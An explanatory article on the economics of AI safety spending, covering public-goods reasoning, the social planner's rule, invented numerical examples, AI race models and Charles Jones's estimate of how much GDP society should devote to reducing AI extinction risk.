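# Estimating how far AI safety effort falls short of the social optimum

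## What an estimate of underprovided safety compares

AI safety effort is the money, computing power, staff and time that go into lowering the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The companies that build AI models supply part of it, and governments, universities and charities supply the rest. Economists have begun to ask whether the total is smaller than society would want, a shortfall they call underprovision. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, thought a shortfall very likely. Other people think present effort is about right, or even too high.

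An estimate of underprovided safety compares the effort that actually takes place with the effort that would be best for society. Researchers can measure actual effort, though often badly. They have to calculate the best level with a model, using assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is, how much it would destroy and how far a given effort lowers the odds.

### Why safety is a public good

Something is a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and if nobody can keep others from using it. National defence is the standard example, and protection from a catastrophe that would hit everyone is another. If a developer finds a way to keep a powerful model under human control, the chance of a worldwide disaster falls for the developer's customers, its rivals, and people who have never used a computer, but the developer cannot charge all these people for the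 benefit.

Even two people can fail to provide something that would benefit them both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob and Sally would each give up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so the station is worth having. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100 for nothing. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the station. The benefit that Bob's payment would bring to Sally is an externality, meaning an effect of someone's decision that falls on others and so does not enter that person's calculation.

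Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that the inputs to safety work (chips, research money, skilled people) are ordinary private goods, which only one project can use at a time. The knowledge this work produces tends to spread. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly gives spillovers and large upfront costs as reasons to suspect that exploratory safety research is undersupplied.

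Suppliers also have a private reason to provide some kinds of safety. For example, a business will pay more for a chatbot that does not insult its customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier, which collects only part of the benefit, could invest too little. Investment above the level that maximises industry profit may still fall short of the social optimum, but the result shows that a shortfall must be established case by case.

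### The planner's rule

To define what is best for society, economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who counts the costs and benefits to everyone. The social optimum is the level of effort this planner would choose.

Write x for safety effort, C(x) for its cost, p(x) for the probability of catastrophe given that effort, and L for the total loss if the catastrophe happens. The planner wants to make C(x) + p(x) × L as small as possible. Another unit of effort is worth adding as long as the fall in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds what the unit costs. The planner stops when the two are equal:

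C′(x) = −p′(x) × L

The left side is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. On the right, −p′(x) is the fall in probability from that unit. A developer that bears only a share s of the loss follows the same rule with s × L in place of L, so it stops earlier if returns to effort diminish.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that deploy AI under the threat of cyberattack, has this structure. If outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the planner faces the firm's problem with the loss multiplied by 1 + e. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the tests that measure AI models, where a producer that captures only a fraction of a test's social value invests too little in its quality.

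Some risk remains at the social optimum, because removing it would mean giving up something worth more than the added safety. A model may also have the social planner choose something other than safety effort. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the planner chooses how much AI capacity to install, and under the model's conditions a small coordinated cut below the competitive level raises human welfare. A finding that there is too much AI is separate from a finding that there is too little safety work, even where the same externality causes both.

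### Putting a figure on the loss

Most of L consists of lives, so expressing it in dollars requires a dollar value for lives. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. They estimate this from the extra wages in dangerous jobs, from purchases of smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or from surveys. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

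American agencies use figures close to that. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* set the value of a statistical life at $9.6 million for a 2015 base year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite the department's 2021 figure of $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, warns against reading the value of a statistical life as the price of any particular life. It is a price for small changes in risk. Cutting the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is a small change for each person, so the method can be applied to it. The method starts to become less reliable for bigger risks. At $10 million a life, escaping a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000,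 which is more than the average American produces in a year.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. Suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe with a probability of 2% if nobody does anything about it, and that the loss would be $100 trillion. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's reach. The other half shrinks with spending, and each $3.5 billion halves what remains of it. With x in billions of dollars,

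p(x) = 1% + 1% × e^(−x/5)

which is the shape of curve that Jones uses as well. The first $3.5 billion takes half a percentage point off the risk, and the next $3.5 billion takes off only a quarter of a point. Those are diminishing returns.

Now take a firm that would bear 1% of the loss, or $1 trillion. Its first dollar of safety spending reduces its expected losses by two dollars. After $3.5 billion the return has fallen to one dollar, so the firm stops, leaving the probability of catastrophe at 1.5%. Another dollar would still reduce society's expected losses by $100, because the full loss is $100 trillion. The planner therefore spends $26.5 billion, which lowers the probability to 1.005%.

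The firm has made no mistake here. It understands the risk perfectly and has spent sensibly on its own account.

### Three things that people call the gap

The *gap in effort* is the difference between $26.5 billion and $3.5 billion, which is $23 billion. Some writers prefer a ratio, which in this example is a little under eight. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims a ratio of more than a thousand.

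The *welfare lost* is the net benefit society forgoes because of the gap. The missing $23 billion would have cut expected losses by $495 billion, so the welfare lost is $472 billion.

The *marginal return* is what the next dollar would achieve, starting from present effort. In the example that is $100.

These quantities do not necessarily rise and fall together. The table uses the same invented catastrophe and firm throughout and varies only how well safety spending works.

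| Spending that halves the removable risk | Firm's effort | Planner's effort | Gap in effort | Welfare lost | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $6.9 billion | $4.6 billion | $94 billion | $100 |
| $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $26.5 billion | $23.0 billion | $472 billion | $100 |
| $14 billion | $0 | $78.2 billion | $78.2 billion | $902 billion | $50 |

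Spending is least effective in the bottom row. The gap in effort is widest there because the planner must spend a great deal to reduce the risk substantially, yet the next dollar does half as much good as in the other rows. A wide gap in effort therefore doesn't prove that the next dollar is a bargain. If spending were so much less effective that halving the removable risk cost more than about $690 billion, the planner would also spend nothing, and there would be no gap.

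Average and marginal returns are also easy to confuse. In the middle row, the missing $23 billion would save an average of about $21 per dollar spent, but the first dollar would save $100. Shulman and Thornley calculate a benefit-cost ratio for a whole package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and they note that the best measures in it will do better than the package as a whole. A funder therefore can't use that kind of ratio to work out what the next grant is worth.

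### Whose losses count

The $100 trillion in the example stood for the losses of everyone alive. A government that counted only its own citizens' losses, say a quarter of the total, would choose $19.6 billion instead of $26.5 billion. If concern for future generations tripled the loss, the optimum would be $32 billion. In Jones's model, counting one future generation as large as the present one triples the loss. The optimum rises slowly because each further halving of the risk removes less risk than the one before. By contrast, the marginal return at the firm's level of effort triples along with the loss, from $100 to $300.

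Whether a safety measure is worth taking can depend on whether one country or several share its cost and benefits. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.1-percentage-point reduction, over a decade, in the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. Using the lowest official value of a statistical life and a steep discount for the ten-year wait, they estimate the benefit to Americans at $646 billion or more. A measure that achieved this reduction for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone, on those cautious assumptions, but worth the money for a coalition of countries that split the cost.

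In some models, the planner considers a much smaller group than a country's population. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two developers racing to build advanced AI, and its planner counts only those two developers' ruin. The planner still requires a larger prize before deployment than the leading developer does, because the leader counts only its own ruin.

Measurement can't settle how much weight to give future people. On the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come to exist are not worse off. The discount rate also matters. Leigh illustrates this in a lecture: at 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now. Shulman and Thornley's argument depends little on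 any of this, because they estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were already alive in 2025.

### Measuring the effort

The other side of the comparison is safety effort, which researchers measure in money, computing power (compute), staff or time. The same laboratory's effort can look large by one measure and small by another. A team of theorists, for example, adds to the headcount but uses very little compute. Two months of tests on a finished model may cost little in salaries but a lot in delayed sales.

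Shares are also hard to interpret without knowing the total they are measured against. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety therefore receives 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute. Total compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so safety compute also doubles if its share stays at 5%. Public targets use different totals too. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, while a group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets. Determining which target is more demanding requires knowing what the compute costs and what else the budget pays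 for.

Time is the hardest of the four to convert into the others because a month of delay has no fixed value. In Gan's model, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks of the current level for longer.

An estimate also depends on what counts as safety work. A narrow definition includes only work to prevent catastrophe, especially the loss of human control over AI, which is the danger in Gan's model. The research that Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund roughly fits this definition. It consists of alignment research, which aims to ensure that even very powerful systems do what people intend, and interpretability research, which aims to explain what goes on inside them. Blomquist and colleagues use a wider definition that includes bias and privacy violations as well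 as long-term risks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is broad in a different way, covering work on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them after release.

Under either definition, safety research overlaps with capability research, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The optimum and the actual budget have to be calculated using the same definition. The shortfall will look too small if the optimum covers only catastrophic risk but the budget includes work on privacy and bias, and too large if the optimum covers every kind of harm but the budget includes only alignment research.

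## Why a developer chooses less safety than a planner would

The firm in the invented example spent $3.5 billion on safety where the planner would have spent $26.5 billion, because the firm bore only 1% of the loss. Real developers may have two more reasons to spend less on safety than a planner would. They can't lose more than they own, and they may want to finish before their rivals do. The same example can show how much each reason matters.

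### The share of the loss

With the example's numbers, a developer that bears a share s of the loss spends 5 × ln(200 × s) billion dollars on safety. The 200 is the number of dollars society saves from the first dollar of safety spending. The planner's share is 100%, so

gap in effort = 5 × ln(1/s)

If the firm bears 10% of the loss from a catastrophe, the gap between its safety spending and the planner's is half what it would be at 1%. At 0.5% or less, the firm spends nothing on safety. As long as the firm spends something, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the gap, because a bigger loss raises the firm's spending and the planner's by the same amount.

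For a real company, s is roughly the company's value divided by the total loss. A company worth $1 trillion that would be worthless after a $100 trillion catastrophe bears 1% of the loss. Including the lives of its staff adds little, since a thousand lives valued at $10 million each come to $10 billion, or 0.01% of the loss.

### What a company cannot pay

Liability law tries to raise s by making companies pay for the harm they do to others. But a company can pay only what it has, and under limited liability its shareholders don't owe the rest. If A stands for its assets, the loss that enters its calculation is

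the smaller of s × L and A

If a court could order the firm in the example to pay for the entire $100 trillion loss, and the firm had the money, it would spend $26.5 billion on safety, as the planner would. With assets of $2 trillion, it would spend $6.9 billion. With $500 billion or less, it would spend nothing, however strict the law is. Limited assets reduce the firm's safety spending only when the loss exceeds them. The $2 trillion firm could pay in full for a $1 trillion accident, so it would spend as much to prevent that accident as the planner would.

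A small effect pushes the firm toward more safety. If it goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so a dollar of safety effectively costs it 1 − p dollars, where p is the probability of bankruptcy. This reduces the cost by only 2% when p is 2%, but would halve it if p were 50%.

Liability gives a developer no extra reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and the company would lose everything it owns whether or not the law made it liable.

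### The prize for finishing first

Now suppose that safety work slows the firm down. Let W be the value of finishing first, and let m be the fall in the firm's chance of doing so for each extra unit of safety effort. The firm then stops where

C′(x) + m × W = −p′(x) × s × L

If another $1 billion of safety spending lowers a firm's chance of winning a $500 billion prize by 0.1 percentage points, each dollar spent on safety costs the firm an extra 50 cents in expected winnings. A firm that bears 1% of the loss would then cut its safety spending from $3.5 billion to $1.4 billion. If the prize were $1 trillion, it would spend nothing on safety. The planner would still spend $26.5 billion if the prize is worth the same to whichever firm wins it, because any fall in one firm's expected winnings is offset by a rise in its rivals'.

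Here the uncounted loss accounts for $23 billion of the gap and the $500 billion prize for only $2 billion. Other assumptions reverse the order. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models N laboratories that choose how fast to develop, and calculates how much risk reduction each one demands before it accepts another month of delay:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × w

The discount rate r is 0.25% a month, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Three laboratories acting as one would accept the delay in return for a 0.25% reduction in risk (strictly, a fall of 0.0025 in the total hazard over the whole period). If they race, each requires a reduction of about 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.5 from the risk each laboratory imposes on the others, and 7.5 from the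 prize.

Gan gets the 7.5 by assuming that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and setting κ to the value that makes them do so. The prize's contribution to the probability of catastrophe also depends on whether it is removed first or second. Gan assumes that racing carries a 75% risk, and joint control lowers this to 6%. Removing the prize first lowers the risk to 12%, about 91% of the total reduction. If the laboratories first take into account all the risk they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then provides the remaining 39% of the reduction. The prize's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25% risk.

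### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

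The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where the teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

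Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They solve the model for three cases.

**If no team knows any team's capability, including its own,** a team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth the safety level times e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team therefore chooses the safety level at which the expected gain equals the expected loss, which is μ/(e × n), or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1.

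**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams choose less safety because they would almost certainly lose otherwise, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning.

When everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. A runner-up that trails by Δ can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by cutting safety that far, which is Δ/e. Two evenly matched teams therefore take almost no precautions.

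With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge generally raise the risk in this table, but there are exceptions for teams and knowledge. Extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Knowing everything can also be safer than knowing only one's own capability. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second.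 Throughout the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing.

The model's payoffs leave out one cause of underprovision, which is harm to bystanders. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero, so it hurts all of them equally. The teams in the model skimp on safety only to win. Adding outsiders whose losses nobody counts would widen the gap between the level of safety the teams choose and the level a planner would choose.

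### Dividing compute between safety and performance

In that model, the only cost of safety is a worse place in the race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make firms pay for it. Each firm buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

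Safety here means the odds that a firm causes no disaster, so a safety value of 4 means a 4 in 5 probability that it causes none. A firm's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all firms. If any firm causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each firm pays its own disaster cost. A firm does not count losses to everyone else in its calculation.

The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. With identical firms, a higher price of compute makes the outcome safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if θ is smaller. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, the cutoff is 1. When θ is 2, doubling the compute used for both safety and performance lowers the odds of safety by 29%, because the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work raises it. When θ is 0.5,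 the same doubling raises the odds by 19%.

Subsidies have less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy to one firm brings the probability of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its competitors drop so far behind that it can stop worrying about them. A small subsidy can make things worse. Subsidising the firm that cares more about safety doesn't always help either. If one firm expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, subsidising it can push the rival to neglect safety, and for many parameter values subsidising the less worried firm is safer. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters, rather than proving them algebraically. They also note that the result about large subsidies would not strictly hold if firms valued performance for its own sake.

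*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a similar choice with a fixed pool of resources. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety. According to Gan's paper on compute, either the firms or a planner divides the resources, and does so only once.

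When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. Restricting resources could therefore lower the risk in one market and raise it in another.

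### When both developers count ruin and race anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives a race towards a bad outcome from the choice of when to deploy. Let V be the value of the finished system, I the cost of deploying it, q the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of ruin to each of the two developers. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

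follower: −(1 − q) × D

A catastrophe would ruin the follower as much as the leader, so the ruin term cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V exceeds I/q, no matter how severe the catastrophe would be.

The leader breaks even only when V reaches (I + (1 − q) × D)/q. The planner adds the two payoffs together, so ruin counts twice, and it waits until V reaches

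(I + 2 × (1 − q) × D)/q

With made-up values of I = $0.9 trillion, q = 90% and D = $10 trillion, the race ends in deployment once the system is worth $1 trillion. The leader breaks even at $2.1 trillion, and the planner would wait until the system is worth $3.2 trillion. If D doubles, the planner's threshold rises to $5.4 trillion, while the racing threshold stays at $1 trillion.

The cancellation depends on each developer assuming that its rival will deploy if it holds back, which rules out both waiting. When the system is worth $1.5 trillion, both would be better off if neither deployed, but neither developer considers that outcome possible. A 2025 model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, lets two players decide whether to accelerate. According to the summary in *Strategic Preemption*, mutual restraint can be stable in that model if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds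 the advantage of moving first. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the decision in RAND's model but not in the first, mostly because the players choose at different stages.

Another condition is that the rival systems are equally safe. A developer that thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80% sees an extra $1 trillion of benefit in going first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so by this reasoning it would deploy even a system with no commercial value, and a greater fear of catastrophe would make it race harder.

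The gap also depends on the winner taking nearly all of the system's value. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower about 34% of that value would raise the racing threshold to the planner's. The planner's threshold, in turn, depends on whose losses it counts. If it counted a total loss of $100 trillion instead of the developers' combined $20 trillion, it would wait until the system was worth $12 trillion.

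Liability can undo the cancellation because only the leader pays it. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a deposit that the developer posts before deployment and loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To match the planner's threshold, the deposit would have to be 2D, or $20 trillion here, which the paper accepts is more than any company or government could post. But this calculation assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas the proposal takes it for any uncertified deployment, safe or not. If an uncertified deployment always forfeited the deposit, 2 × (1 − q) × D, or $2 trillion, would be enough, and a company might conceivably raise that much.

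### Sizes and directions

Two of these models quantify the shortfall, though neither expresses it as missing safety effort. The preemption model gives the difference between two deployment thresholds. In that model, safety improves only with time and at a fixed rate, so developers can increase it only by waiting. Gan gives the shortfall in months and probabilities. Racing laboratories finish the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69. But every laboratory in his model devotes 5% of its compute to safety throughout, and the common rule maximises only the laboratories' joint payoff, leaving out customers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

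*Racing to the Precipice* calculates probabilities of disaster but has no planner to compare them with. A planner in that model would always choose total safety, because precautions use no money and cause no delay. All of the risk in the table would then count as excess, which is too simple for a world where safety takes money or time. Jensen and colleagues find that the person setting compute prices in their model wants more safety, but they don't calculate how much would be best. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include a planner in their model, but the findings they report about market structure and resources also give only the direction of effects, not their size.

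Converting any of these into a shortfall in dollars would require values for s, m and W. Estimating s takes accounting and guesswork about the loss. The other two are harder to estimate because they depend on how much a month's head start is worth and how much safety work slows a developer down.

### When racing need not lower safety

If safe systems also perform better, the conflict between safety and performance largely disappears. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, this happens when the parameter θ is low or negative, and firms then stay safe even when they are closely matched. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it were powerful but unsafe.

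Firms may also hold back out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is currently safe. Equally advanced firms can both pause without government involvement if they are not too far past the safe level, but beyond a certain point they race. They can still race even when safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

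If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing late or keeping some research private would bring back part of the race.

Competition can make firms deploy too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, especially when firms use similar technology. But a firm may also wait for its rivals to deploy first and learn from what goes wrong. If enough firms wait, too few enter the market.

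## Jones's calculation of how much society should spend

Models of racing developers mostly show that safety effort is too low, but not by how many dollars. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates what share of its income a society should give up to make extinction less likely. He does not model developers, and he assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. (In an earlier paper, he examined at what level of risk building it would be worthwhile.) In most of the cases he considers, society should spend at least 1% of GDP every year. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school.

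Jones's published figures appear to compare ten years of benefit with one year of cost. If both cover ten years, optimal spending in his main case falls to zero, though it is still large if the risk is 5%. The correction does not affect the structure of the model.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones got the idea from the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans. He treats this as a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. A danger from AI that is at least as large might therefore justify giving up a similar share of GDP.

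Jones uses the pandemic analogy only briefly. The pandemic was fairly short, and he sees little reason to think that losing 4% of output was the right amount. The 0.3% is also a poor measure of what the lost output achieved, because it counts the people who died despite the precautions. The comparison has no figure for the deaths that the precautions prevented.

In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated how much society should have been willing to pay to avoid COVID-19 deaths. Assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, they arrived at 28% of GDP. They calculated this from the value of a statistical life, so it isn't separate evidence of what people will actually give up.

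Jones's quickest argument about AI uses the same value, which makes escaping a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP per person, around $85,000. But this is the most people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely. How much they should spend depends on how much risk the money removes.

### The consumer's problem

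Jones lets one typical consumer stand for everybody. The consumer receives an income over a period of T years, spends a share x of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period AI either causes extinction or doesn't, and after that the danger is over. With income set to 1, the consumer chooses x to maximise

u(1 − x) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V

Here u(1 − x) is the utility (roughly, the satisfaction) from consumption during the period, p(x) is the probability of extinction, and V is the utility of the rest of the consumer's life. The factor β is a little below 1 because the consumer cares slightly less about later years.

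The best x satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

u′(1 − x) = −p′(x) × β × V

This is the planner's rule, with utility in place of dollars. The left side is the utility lost by consuming slightly less.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(1 − x) × (1 − x) turns the condition into a product of three things:

x/(1 − x) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in units of consumption. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023.

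Jones tries some low numbers first. Suppose that 1% more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01% of itself, and that the risk is 1%. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

### The risk function and its baseline values

The effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent, so Jones needs a full curve for the risk. It has the same shape as the one in the invented example:

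p(x) = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × x)]

The risk without spending is p₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. Spending a share x of income for T years uses T × x years of GDP, and each year of GDP spent removes a fraction ξ of the remaining removable risk.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, p₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0% to 100% |
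| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes, ξ | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. This is a pessimistic assumption about how much spending can reduce the risk. Later sections discuss the evidence for it and for the 1%.

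Jones keeps two other values fixed. The consumer discounts the future by 1% a year, and marginal utility (the utility of one more dollar) is proportional to the inverse square of consumption. So a consumer who has already given up 15.8% of consumption loses about 41% more utility from giving up another dollar than one who has given up nothing. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

Jones adjusts the $10 million value of life because the danger comes at the end of the ten-year period. His typical American is 40 years old with 40 years left to live. Ten years later only 30 remain, so the value of life falls to $7.5 million, which after discounting equals about 122 years of consumption. Eliminating the half of a 1% risk that can be removed is therefore worth 0.5% of 122, or about 0.61 of a year's consumption. That is roughly $34,000 per person.

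### The optimum and how it moves

With the baseline values the first-order condition becomes

2^(10x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

The 2 reflects the assumption that spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk. The 4.23 is what the first dollar of spending returns, as Jones counts it. Both sides are close to 3 when x is 15.8%, so Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP. This removes about two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

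Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 33% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 76% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 87% |
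| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 44% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 75% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 44% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 87% |

Optimal spending exceeds 5% of GDP in every case. As spending becomes more effective, the optimum rises and then falls. It is 7.2% when a year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk and 15.8% when it would remove half. It falls to 12.5% when a year's GDP would remove four-fifths, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction.

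Similarly, if the danger comes in 20 years, society can pay less each year and still spend more in total.

Including the future generation in the last row triples the loss, because Jones values each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old American. He calls this a quite limited degree of altruism, and it nearly doubles optimal spending.

### Ten million simulations

Nobody knows the right value for any of these quantities, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times. Each run drew each of the five values in the first table at random, with every number in its range equally likely.

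| | Main simulations | One future generation counts | Risk anywhere from 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with an optimum of at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs with an optimum of zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

Optimal spending falls between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the main runs, so it tends to be either large or zero. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, reported that spending at least 1% a year was justified in "almost every scenario". That fits the cases that vary one assumption at a time, but in the simulations spending that much was justified in about two runs in three.

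The 8.1% figure is the average of the amounts that would be best if people knew which run described the world. Since they don't know, they have to choose one amount for all the possibilities, and the best choice can be quite different from that average.

### When the optimum is zero

Each additional dollar in this model removes less risk than the dollar before it and costs more utility. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later one is. Society should spend nothing when

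u′(1) > −p′(0) × β × V

Putting in the risk function gives

−ln(1 − ξ) × T × W < 1

where W is the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. Jones replaces −ln(1 − ξ) with ξ, which is close enough when ξ is small, and gets the simpler test ξ × T × W < 1. At the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. (Without the shortcut it is the 4.23 from the previous equation.)

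Dividing any one of the factors by five would lower the result from 3 to 0.6 and make the optimal spending zero. That would happen if money could remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%, or if spending a year's GDP removed only 10% of the removable part. The optimum would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%. With everything else at the baseline, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%.

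### Ten years of cost

Jones describes the optimum as a share of GDP to spend every year until the danger comes. Spending 15.8% for ten years would use up 1.58 years of income. But removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.61 of a year's income, and this spending removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth 0.41 of a year's income. In dollars, each person would pay about $88,000 for about $23,000 worth of safety.

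Nobody in the model should agree to pay 15.8% of income to remove part of the removable risk, because they would pay at most 6% for ten years to remove all of it.

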